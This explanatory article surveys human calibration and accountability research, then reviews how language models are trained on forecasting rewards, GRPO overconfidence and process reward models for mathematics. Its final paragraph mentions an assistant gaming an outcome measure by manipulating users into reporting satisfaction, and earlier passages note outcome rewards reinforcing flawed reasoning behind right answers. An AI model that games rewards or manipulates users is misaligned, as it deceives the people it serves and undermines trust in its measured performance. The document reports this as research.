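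More recent work suggests that even short training can help a little. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice studied 153 business students who made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) argues that organisations should measure whether people's judgment is working and then try to improve it, rather than keep adding to the list of known biases.

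But a forecaster can be poorly calibrated on one set of forecasts without having made a mistake. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Dana's office will close and everyone will leave, and a 70% chance that it will stay open and everyone will stay. Dana should give each employee a 70% chance of staying, yet the share who stay will be either 0% or 100%. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that forecasters who receive no outcome feedback should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. They conclude that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced".

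### Judging a decision by its result

A calibration report covers many forecasts, so good and bad luck tend to average out when the events are independent. Luck matters much more when someone evaluates a single decision. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision as better because it turned out well, even when the result is no evidence of how good the decision was.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested this in five experiments. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His doctor chose to operate, and the students read either that the operation succeeded or that the man died. They rated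 the decision 0.85 on average after the success and −0.05 after the death, although the doctor knew the same facts in both versions.

Across all the matched cases, students rated decisions 0.70 points higher when they turned out well. They gave the successful version a higher rating in 44% of pairs and a lower one in 9%. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should affect their ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the outcomes, but their ratings showed the bias too.

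Students might have thought the doctor knew more than they did, so another experiment used gambles with known odds. Students read about a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, they rated his decision more highly when they learned that he would have lost the gamble.

In the last experiment, 111 students imagined that another student was choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the other student drew a red card from the unknown deck, switched to the evenly split deck and won again. The switch was a mistake, because the red card was a reason to think the unknown deck had more red cards than black. In another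 version, the other student drew a black card from the unknown deck, sensibly switched and lost again.

After the two wins, 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the other student choose for them, and one became less willing. After the two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Participants therefore put more trust in the worse decision-maker.

Outcome bias differs from hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was. Baron and Hershey stated the probabilities to keep hindsight bias from explaining their results. In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch also treat the two biases as independent. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated Baron and Hershey's first experiment online with 692 people and again found that people rated decisions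 more favourably when the outcomes were good.

Outcomes can still be informative. The first card from the unknown deck is useful evidence about the next draw. If a patient dies and nobody knows what the surgeon knew, the death is some evidence of a bad decision. Over many cases, outcomes can also show whether one way of making decisions works better than another. But it is a mistake to judge a single decision by its outcome when the odds and the decision-maker's information are already known.

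### Accountability for the procedure

One way to avoid punishing people for bad luck is to judge them on how they made a decision. Under *process accountability*, people expect to explain their reasoning or show that they followed a good procedure. Under *outcome accountability*, they answer only for results. Most organisations use a mixture of the two, according to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*.

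Process accountability gives people an incentive to follow a procedure, rather than information about the task or their own performance. In election forecasting, for example, telling people how often incumbents lose is task information, and showing them how overconfident they were in past elections is information about their performance. Scoring them on whether they looked up how often incumbents lose is an incentive. It can make them more diligent, but their forecasts will improve only if the procedure helps. In Stone and Opel's experiment, every student could win the same cash prize for accuracy, so the groups differed in the information they received and not in their incentives.

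Researchers have generally favoured process accountability over outcome accountability because they worry that people who must answer for results become anxious, think less carefully and stick with failing plans. In 1996 Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared the two by asking people to judge the attitudes of others. The researchers likened outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which adds pressure without showing the player what to do. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) cite Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's work as evidence that accountability can improve the calibration of probability estimates.

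The advantage of process accountability depends on the task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) ran three studies in which people made judgments from several cues. Process accountability consistently led to better judgments than outcome accountability in fairly simple tasks, where people could consider each cue separately, but had no such advantage in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one cue depended on the others. The researchers concluded that process accountability improves people's analysis of individual cues, which is not enough when the combination matters. A later study found no benefit, judging by its title, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

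### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so people had little time to learn from their results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) studied 1,850 volunteers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. From August 2014 to June 2015, the volunteers could forecast up to 137 world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could update their forecasts at any time.

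Everyone first took a 90-minute course on forecasting methods, such as checking how often similar events had happened and reviewing past mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned people to be judged on outcomes, on process or on both equally. Some worked alone and others in teams.

The outcome group received Brier scores as the questions were settled. The process group received a monthly score from 0 to 100. Half of this score was based on activities associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and reading news stories. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated how useful the written explanations were and how well they applied the course. The process group also learned how each event turned out, but did not receive detailed Brier scores until the tournament ended.

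Chang and colleagues measured accuracy by averaging the forecasts within each group and scoring the averages. Their version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, so their scores are about twice as high as on the scale used above. They also measured how often other forecasters changed their predictions after reading an explanation from each group.

| Judged on | Brier score of the average forecast | Readings that led to a changed prediction |
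|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The outcome group and the group judged on both were significantly more accurate than the process group. The gap between the outcome and process groups was smaller for individual forecasters and was not significant when the researchers used absolute errors instead of squared ones. Individuals judged on both were about as accurate as those judged on outcomes alone.

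Chang and colleagues expected process accountability to help at first, because people could rely on proven methods while they learned. But individuals held accountable for process and those held accountable for outcomes were about equally accurate on early questions, and the outcome group did better on later ones. This pattern fits the idea that people judged on outcomes learned more from their results.

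The weak results of the process group are surprising because people who reported using the course's methods more often were more accurate in all three groups. Perhaps better forecasters used the methods more, or used them when they were most helpful. Rewarding an activity can also lead people to do more of it without doing it well. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process group.

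Process accountability did make people better at sharing what they knew. Readers changed their predictions about 30% more often after reading an explanation from the process group than after reading one from the outcome group. Across all groups, 85% of these changes made the reader's forecast more accurate, and the average improvement per change was similar across groups. So the process group's explanations were more persuasive, but they didn't help each persuaded reader more. The researchers had partly rewarded this, since the process score depended on how useful other forecasters found the explanations.

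The tournament also included a separate comparison with people who were not accountable and received no feedback on process or outcomes. Their average forecast scored 0.411, against 0.282 for a group held accountable for outcomes. This is weak evidence about accountability itself, because the groups also differed in feedback and training, and Chang and colleagues note that people were not randomly assigned to the unaccountable group. Training probably explains little of the gap, because among people judged on outcomes, those with and without the course did about equally well.

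The comparison between outcome and process accountability is stronger, but it still mixes the effects of incentives and information, because the outcome group had a reason to be accurate and also received regular measurements of its accuracy. An experiment could separate these effects by giving everyone Brier scores but rewarding only some people for good ones.

The tournament's results match de Langhe and colleagues' finding that process accountability has no general advantage on complex tasks. They conflict with the laboratory studies in which judging people on outcomes made their judgments worse. Those studies mostly used short, stable tasks with little randomness and methods known to work, while the forecasters had ten months, over a hundred questions and clear scores. Outcome accountability may not work as well when chance plays a larger role. *Accounting For The Situational Context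 Of Accountability* (2017), a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, found that accountability generally did not help on highly random tasks and sometimes worsened performance.

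## Rewarding a model on events that are partly random

In the ten-month tournament, people who received Brier scores made better forecasts than people judged on their methods. Developers can use the same score as the reward when training a language model. Because each outcome is partly random, a good forecast will often receive a lower reward than a bad one. Whether the model still learns to forecast well depends on how the training program combines many such rewards.

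### Why the true probability earns the most

A forecaster gets the best Brier score on average by stating the true probability, but that isn't always the answer that usually wins on a single event. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, answers of 0.7 and 1 compare as follows:

| Answer | Penalty if the event happens (70%) | Penalty if it does not (30%) | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
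| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

When each event has a 70% chance of happening, an answer of 1 scores better than an answer of 0.7 on 70% of events, but only by 0.09. On the other 30% it scores worse by 0.51. The answer of 0.7 has the better total score about 85% of the time over ten such events, and about 97% of the time over thirty. The reward therefore works only if the training program adds up the sizes of these differences instead of counting how often each answer scores better.

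Rewarding a model on the outcomes of partly random events doesn't require knowing their true probabilities or seeing any event happen twice. The model can't learn an event's probability from its single outcome, but over thousands of different questions it can learn forecasting habits that work across many of them, such as how much a single news report should change a forecast.

If a model earned 1 for predicting the right event and 0 otherwise, it would do best by always naming the more likely event, and the score would not train it to distinguish a 60% chance from a 95% chance. The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is strictly proper like the Brier score. But a wrong answer given with probability 1 receives an infinite penalty, so developers have to cap it. *AlphaBet* does this by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, and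 includes a proof that the capped score is no longer strictly proper. For example, a forecaster who thinks an event has a chance of 0.0005 would do slightly better by answering 0.

The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty never exceeds 1. The forecasting company Mantic trained models with both scores and found training more stable with the Brier score, according to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Mantic suggests that the limit on the penalty may be the reason.

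### How GRPO uses the rewards

Many developers use a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics in 2024. For a forecasting question, it works like this:

1. The model answers the same question several times, usually between 4 and 32. Its text is partly random, so the reasoning and the final probability vary.
2. The scoring rule gives each answer a reward.
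3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
5. It makes the text of answers with positive results more likely, and the text of answers with negative results less likely, in proportion to their size.

Steps 3 and 4 give each answer $i$ an *advantage* of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

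where $r_i$ is its reward.

Subtracting the average reward removes the luck that all the answers share. If something very unlikely happens, every sensible forecast earns a poor reward, but the best of them still has a positive advantage. The average also replaces a second model that older methods need to estimate the expected reward. Levy's University of Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025), puts the memory saving at about 40%.

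The method assigns credit crudely, because every piece of text in an answer gets the same advantage. If a model finds an important fact but misreads it and gives a bad forecast, training makes both the search and the misreading less likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard questions on a similar scale. If only one of 32 attempts at a mathematics problem is right, the division gives that attempt a large advantage of about 5.6. The division changes how much each problem counts but not which answer is best, because the right answer is the same on every attempt. With random events, the best-scoring answer depends on the outcome.

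### Why the division causes overconfidence

Suppose a model answers 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 equally often for the 70% event. The second and third columns below show each answer's reward minus the average reward. The last two show that difference averaged over many such events, without and with the division.

| Answer | If the event happens | If it does not | Average without division | Average with division |
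|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 0.9 | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

Without the division, the true probability gets the highest average. With it, 0.9 does best and 0.7 becomes slightly less likely.

The rewards differ much more when the event fails to happen, with a standard deviation of 0.168 compared with 0.057 when it happens. Those larger differences should discourage overconfidence, but dividing by the standard deviation shrinks them to the same scale as the small gains from overconfident answers that turned out right, and those gains are more common.

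The size of the error follows from a formula that Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derived in approximate form. If $\sigma_1$ is the standard deviation of the rewards when the event happens and $\sigma_0$ when it does not, the training program in effect treats the true probability $p$ as

$$\tilde p = \frac{p/\sigma_1}{p/\sigma_1 + (1-p)/\sigma_0}.$$

For the four answers above, that turns 0.70 into 0.87. As the model's answers rise, the two standard deviations move further apart and the error grows, so the model drifts towards certainty. For answers of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, the formula gives 0.94.

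### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this with 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true probability, and a coin weighted to match decided each answer. A very simple model learned to choose a probability from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on real biology experiments in which scientists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down one gene at a time. The model had to predict whether turning down a given gene would strongly affect a certain pattern of activity in other genes, and the test used genes not in its training data.

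They measured *expected calibration error*, the average gap in a calibration report between the stated probabilities and the shares of events that happened. Dana's error would be 0.12.

| Experiment | Training | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial questions | With division | 0.239 | 75% |
| Artificial questions | Without division | 0.002 | 75% |
| Gene experiments | With division | 0.292 | 67% |
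| Gene experiments | Without division | 0.036 | 68% |

Accuracy, the share of questions on which the model gave the actual result a probability above 50%, barely changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. With division by the standard deviation, the simple model learned to give the highest available probability to every category with a true probability above 50%, and the lowest to every category below it. It therefore treated a 60% chance and a 90% chance alike, which also worsened its discrimination. Two other common training methods, which don't use this division, produced well-calibrated models.

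In the gene experiments, the model trained with the division began to do worse on validation questions early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec kept training it to see where its predictions would settle. The result therefore doesn't show the best that training with the division can do, since a developer who stopped early would have had a less overconfident model. Both experiments used the logarithmic score, but Bereket and Leskovec's calculations show the same bias with the Brier score.

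Models that forecast world events have the same problem. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues report that when they trained a model with the division and a Brier reward, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the figure was 7.9%, but the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish. They added penalties for such text when they trained on more questions.

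*AlphaBet* extends the analysis to questions with several possible answers, where the division can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one option to another. In practice, the division made the forecasts too extreme. The paper's Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the options and runs from 0 (best) to 2. With a logarithmic reward, the model scored 0.687 without the division and 0.779 with it, which is slightly worse than the 0.771 it would have scored by giving every option the same probability. The model picked the right option about equally often with and without the division.

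### Forecasters trained on outcomes

When developers avoid the division, outcome rewards can produce useful forecasters. Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. If a bet that pays $1 when an event happens costs 70 cents, the price implies that traders think the event has about a 70% chance. For each question, the researchers chose a random date before the market was due to close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. They later added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

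The model saw each question only once, in order of date. The researchers avoided repeating questions because a model that sees them again after the outcomes are known tends to learn the answers instead of learning to forecast. They then tested the model on 1,265 questions about later events:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with GRPO, no division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
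| Trained with ReMax, average of seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is another method that subtracts a baseline from the reward without dividing by the standard deviation. Training clearly improved both accuracy and calibration. The evidence that the small model beat o1, then one of the strongest models, is weaker. Only the average of seven forecasts was significantly more accurate than o1, and averaging alone usually improves forecasts. Both trained models were still far behind the market.

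In 2026 Mantic trained a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions with a Brier reward and no division. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro's. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

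Rewards can teach a model to use its evidence better, but they can't make up for evidence it doesn't have. Mantic collected research on each question before training and gave the model tools for building a probability distribution. Thinking Machines reports that training added 7 points with the research and tools, but only 3 without them.

More recent developers therefore let the model search for evidence during training, so that the outcome reward also affects how it searches. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, did this with 2,113 Polymarket questions, filtering out information published after the forecast date. Training reduced calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and the average number of searches from 3.8 to 2.25. The model also learned to finish the task, submitting a forecast for nearly all questions, up from 79% before training.

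On 265 test questions, the trained model practically tied with Claude Opus 4.5, which is much more expensive to run. Their Brier scores were 0.254 and 0.256, both slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The researchers made the questions hard by leaving out any with a market probability below 10% or above 90%. But the market scored 0.189 on the same questions, so better forecasts were possible.

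*AlphaBet* gives clearer evidence of what a model learns when it does its own searching. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 events. The model forecast each event on several dates before the outcome was known, and each forecast received a separate reward. On later events, its score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on the scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better, and the share of events where it picked the right option rose from 41.6% to 50.5%.

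To separate better searching from better judgment, the researchers saved the articles the model found before and after training and gave both sets to several models that could not search. Every model forecast better with the articles found after training, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. It was ahead by 0.035 even without articles, so it probably learned, in part, to set sensible probabilities when it knew little.

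Training the model to forecast each event on several dates also helped. A model trained on one date per event scored 0.668. The extra dates give the model practice with different amounts of evidence, though they add no new outcomes, since the same result settles every forecast for an event. The benefit was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

A variant of the model that kept a notebook from one date to the next did slightly worse than the version without notes. The researchers attribute this to the training program, which rewarded each forecast separately and so did not reward the model for writing notes that improved later forecasts.

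Most of this training used past events that the model didn't know about, so nobody had to wait for the results. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that instead trains models on current questions and rewards them once the outcomes are known. Its models improved over consecutive days of training. Developers can also turn news articles into large numbers of questions. *Curating the Future* reports that training on these questions without filtering them made performance worse, but that a carefully selected set was valuable for training.

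A good calibration score doesn't show that a model's written reasoning is sound, as Bereket and Leskovec note about their own results. An outcome reward makes bad reasoning more likely when it happens to end in a good forecast. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) makes a similar point about lucky guesses and discusses rubric rewards as a way to credit the research itself.

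### Rewarding an answer and its confidence together

The forecasters above chose probabilities for outcomes that someone else had listed. A model can also answer an open question, such as who will win an election, and state how confident it is. The reward then has to encourage both a good answer and honest confidence.

If the model receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so it can claim 100% every time without penalty. If the reward is instead a Brier score for confidence alone, a model asked who will win an election could get a perfect score by naming someone who isn't running and stating 0% confidence.

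Combining the two avoids both problems. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $u$ be the model's stated confidence. The reward is

$$c - (u-c)^2.$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the best confidence to state is again $p$, which gives an average reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, naming a candidate with a 60% chance of winning and stating 60% confidence gives an average reward of 0.36, while naming someone who cannot win and stating 0% confidence gives 0.

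*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) tested a reward that combines correctness with a Brier term. According to Xu and colleagues, adding the Brier term improved both accuracy and calibration. OpenForecaster, a model for open-ended forecasting, uses a similar reward in which correctness counts twice as much. When the *AlphaBet* researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air this way, it improved less than with their own method. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the OpenForecaster version learned from fixed passages and never practised searching.

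### Turning arithmetic answers into coin flips

If chance makes the outcome a poor training signal, developers could instead reward a model for matching an estimate of the probability. For a fair die, they would compare the model's forecast of rolling a six with 1/6 rather than with the result of one roll.

To test how much this could help, Levy used school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. Some models earned rewards for getting close to the true answer. For others, Levy used the answer as the percentage chance that the target would be 100 rather than 0, so an answer of 70 gave a 70% chance of a target of 100. A third group earned rewards only for writing answers in the right format.

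In every case, Levy measured how often the model gave the true answer:

| Reward based on | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| True answers | 0.75 |
| Format only | 0.675 |
| Coin flips | about 0.65 |

The figure for coin flips is an average over several runs after 512 problems, with a standard deviation of 0.025. Results depended heavily on how the coins landed. In two early runs that differed only in their coin flips, one model did almost as well as a model trained on true answers, and the other did about as well as one trained with the format reward.

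Levy concluded that the noise was usually harmful. The gap between true answers and coin flips is about four standard deviations, so luck is unlikely to explain it. The gap between coin flips and the format reward is only one standard deviation, which is weak evidence that coin flips are worse than no information about the answer.

The comparison also put the models trained on coin flips at a disadvantage, because Levy trained all the models with the standard form of GRPO, including the division. The division pushes answers away from the truth and towards 0 or 100 when the target is a coin flip, but it doesn't change which answer is best when the target is the true answer.

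In a note added to the thesis in October 2026, Levy says the arithmetic experiments came before Bereket and Leskovec's paper, regrets not noticing the problem, and believes it weakens the outcome-based results. Repeating the experiment without the division would show how much of the harm came from chance alone.

Levy had also tried to train models on real questions that had already been settled, using old versions of Wikipedia articles as evidence. The models ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy blamed the noise in the outcomes, but Turtel and colleagues' success with 10,000 questions shows that noisy outcomes don't always prevent learning. The division doesn't obviously explain the failure, since it normally makes forecasts too extreme.

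### Market prices as targets

Nobody knows the true probability of most real events, so Levy used Polymarket prices as an estimate. The training questions were the 512 with the most trading. For each one, another AI system wrote a short summary of the news, and the reward depended on how closely the model's forecast matched the market price $m$:

$$m \ln q + (1-m)\ln(1-q)$$

This is the expected logarithmic score of a forecast $q$ if the market price $m$ is the true probability, and it is highest when $q$ equals $m$. Levy trained three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model and compared them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older and larger model with no special forecasting training.

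| Model | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | |

Scores closer to zero are better, and answering 50% every time would score −0.69. Before training, the Qwen models scored worse than that, and Claude scored only slightly better. After training, all three Qwen models scored better than Claude.

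The larger Qwen models were not clearly better than the smallest after training. Levy thinks the short summaries limited how well any of them could do. With longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small models.

These scores measure agreement with the market rather than with what happened. Part of the improvement may come from learning what Polymarket prices usually look like, which Claude had no chance to do. The test questions were the last 128 that the models saw in training, and they were not about later events. Each was scored before the models had learned from it. A few summaries also revealed the price or a figure close to it, though Levy calculates that this could have changed the gaps between models by at most about 0.04.

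The experiment shows that a model can learn to imitate prices from only a few hundred questions, but not that prices are better than outcomes for learning to forecast events. Levy's attempt with real outcomes used different questions, different evidence and the flawed division, so the two results can't be compared directly.

### Noise or bias

Xu and colleagues describe the choice between outcomes and prices as a trade-off between variance and bias. An outcome is a very noisy estimate of an event's probability, but it isn't systematically too high or too low. A price is much less noisy, but it may be wrong because few people are trading or traders copy one another.

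If an event has a 70% chance, a single outcome used as an estimate of that chance has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. If the event could be repeated under the same conditions, the mean of $n$ outcomes would have an average squared error of $0.21/n$. A price that is off by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01, the same as the mean of 21 repetitions. A price that is off by 0.05 is equivalent to 84 repetitions, and one that is off by 0.2 is equivalent to about five.

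Real events rarely repeat exactly, but a model can learn from similar ones. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, argue that prices are better targets when the training data contains few similar events, and outcomes are better when it contains many. For a presidential election, the price is the better target because there are few comparable elections. With thousands of similar questions about daily temperatures, the noise in the outcomes would largely average out.

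Errors in prices can also average out if some prices are too high and others too low, but an error that many prices share will persist. If traders consistently overestimate the chance of dramatic events, a model trained on their prices will learn to do the same, and training on more questions will only make it reproduce the mistake more accurately. People face the same difficulty in a wicked environment.

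A model trained only on prices also has no incentive to do better than the market. Suppose the price implies an 80% chance and the model has evidence that the true chance is 70%. Answering 70% gets the highest average reward if the model is scored on the outcome, but if it is scored against the price, it gets a higher reward for repeating the traders' mistake and answering 80%.

Markets are usually more accurate than models, but a model that is less accurate overall can still capture information that market prices don't reflect. Turtel and colleagues simulated small bets on all 1,265 of their test questions and found that their best model would have made a profit of $52 on bets costing $433. Nearly all of the profit came from questions that were priced close to even. Training the model to match market prices could remove the information that made those bets profitable.

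Showing a model the market price causes a similar problem. Afifi and colleagues found that when models could see it, their forecasts all moved towards it and none reliably beat it. The researchers therefore hid the price during training and testing, so that a model could earn rewards only by using its own research and prior knowledge.

Developers can combine the market price and the outcome in one target. Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 method in which Halawi and colleagues accepted any forecast between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, forecasts from 60% to 75% counted as correct. The outcome could therefore move the target, but one surprising event could not move it all the way to 0% or 100%.

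Another option is to reward the model for the outcome but subtract a penalty for straying from the market price. Lee and colleagues suggest making this penalty smaller for markets with few traders, where prices are less reliable. They also suggest using later prices as targets for earlier forecasts. If a company plans to launch a rocket by June, the price in February, after an important test, reflects information that was not available in December. A model could use that price as the target for its December forecast before anyone knows whether the launch succeeded.

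## Rewarding a model's individual reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of an answer separately, so training can encourage the good steps and discourage the bad ones, which a single outcome reward cannot do. Most of the research is about mathematics, where a knowledgeable person can usually tell whether a step is right.

### Building and using a step scorer

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, built an early process reward model for school arithmetic problems. The usual method has four parts:

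1. A language model writes solutions one step at a time. In this experiment, each line was a step and the last line gave the answer.
2. People or computer programs label the steps in a sample of solutions as right or wrong.
3. The developers train a second model, the scorer, to predict each label from the problem and the steps so far.
4. The scorer then rates steps in new solutions.

Training usually penalizes the scorer on each step by the negative of the logarithmic score that Levy used to match forecasts to market prices. The step's label, which can be any number from 0 to 1, replaces the market price.

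Developers can have the model solve a problem many times and keep the solution with the best scores. They can also generate several candidates for the next step and continue from the highest-scoring one, or use the scores as rewards in training.

To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine each solution's step scores into one score. If ten steps each score 0.95, their average is 0.95 but their product is 0.60. If one of those scores falls to 0.10, the average is still 0.87, while the product drops to 0.06. An average can therefore hide a fatal mistake, but a product can give a good solution a low score because an unreliable scorer misjudged one step.

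### Three sources of labels

Uesato and colleagues paid people to label the steps in a model's solutions. The annotators saw the problem, a correct solution and the model's solution, and marked the model's first major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as right, and the mistake and all later steps counted as wrong. The researchers discarded about 20% of the data because the problem was ambiguous or the annotator often disagreed with others, which left 9,856 labelled steps.

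A cheaper method requires only the correct final answer to each problem. The model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of these continuations that end correctly. If 6 of 8 are correct, the label is 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.15 because there are so few continuations. Some developers instead label a step as right if at least one continuation succeeds, which is lenient. With eight continuations, a step from which only 10% would succeed still has a 57% chance of being labeled right.

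Labels from continuations can also be wrong because they depend on later steps. Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pencils, 4 pencils break, and the problem asks how many are left. A solution starts with "3 × 12 = 34". If six of eight continuations correct 34 to 36 and reach the right answer, 32, the wrong step still gets 0.75. A correct step in a hard problem can get 0 because the model can't finish the solution.

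Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared such labels with human ones. They applied the lenient rule to continuations written by seven models. The labels matched the human ones on only 61% to 67% of steps. Larger models' labels matched no more often, perhaps because those models are better at repairing mistakes.

A third option is to have another language model judge each step. Xie and colleagues used a judge in a limited role, to find continuations that had succeeded by correcting the step in question. Counting these as failures raised agreement with the human labels to between 67% and 71%. They then trained scorers and tested them on four sets of mathematics problems. For flawed solutions, a scorer had to find the first wrong step. These are simple averages across the four sets:

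| Scorer | Correct on flawed solutions | Correct on sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels from continuations | 20% | 71% |
| Trained after the judge's corrections | 35% | 72% |
| Retrained after further corrections | 47% | 74% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 54% | 73% |

The further corrections replaced a label with the scorer's own prediction when the two differed greatly. Nearly all of the improvement was on flawed solutions. This would be expected if training on the original labels had led the scorer to accept mistakes that the model could repair.

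### What the labels add

Labels from continuations are based only on the correct final answers, with no other knowledge of the task, but they spread the information in the outcomes across the steps, which can be very useful. If 6 of 8 continuations succeed from one step but only 1 of 8 from the next, the solution probably went wrong at the second step. A single reward for the whole answer would not show where the error occurred.

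Someone who knows the subject can add information that the outcomes don't contain. A teacher can mark "3 × 12 = 34" as wrong even if the model corrects the error in every continuation, and can approve a good step that the model can't yet use. Such feedback is closer to task information in the experiments on people. A judging model can also add knowledge, but it passes on its own misconceptions too.

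### Outcomes and steps in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues compared the two approaches using a 70-billion-parameter model. Some versions learned from human-written solutions and others only from whether their final answers were right. Each version attempted every problem 96 times, then chose an answer either by majority vote or with a scorer. People also checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each system.

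| Model learned from | Answer chosen by | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Scorer trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Scorer trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Scorer trained on human step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

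Learning from final answers alone produced almost as many right answers as learning from full solutions, but more of them came from flawed reasoning. One such solution reached the correct answer, that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but included the statement "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for flawed reasoning are rough because the human raters often disagreed. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if one was enough.

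The scorer trained on outcomes learned from labels that marked every step of a solution as correct if the final answer was correct, which amounts to judging each step by a single continuation. Surprisingly, its scores agreed with human step labels on 85% of steps, but with outcome-based labels on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the scorer than working out the final answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

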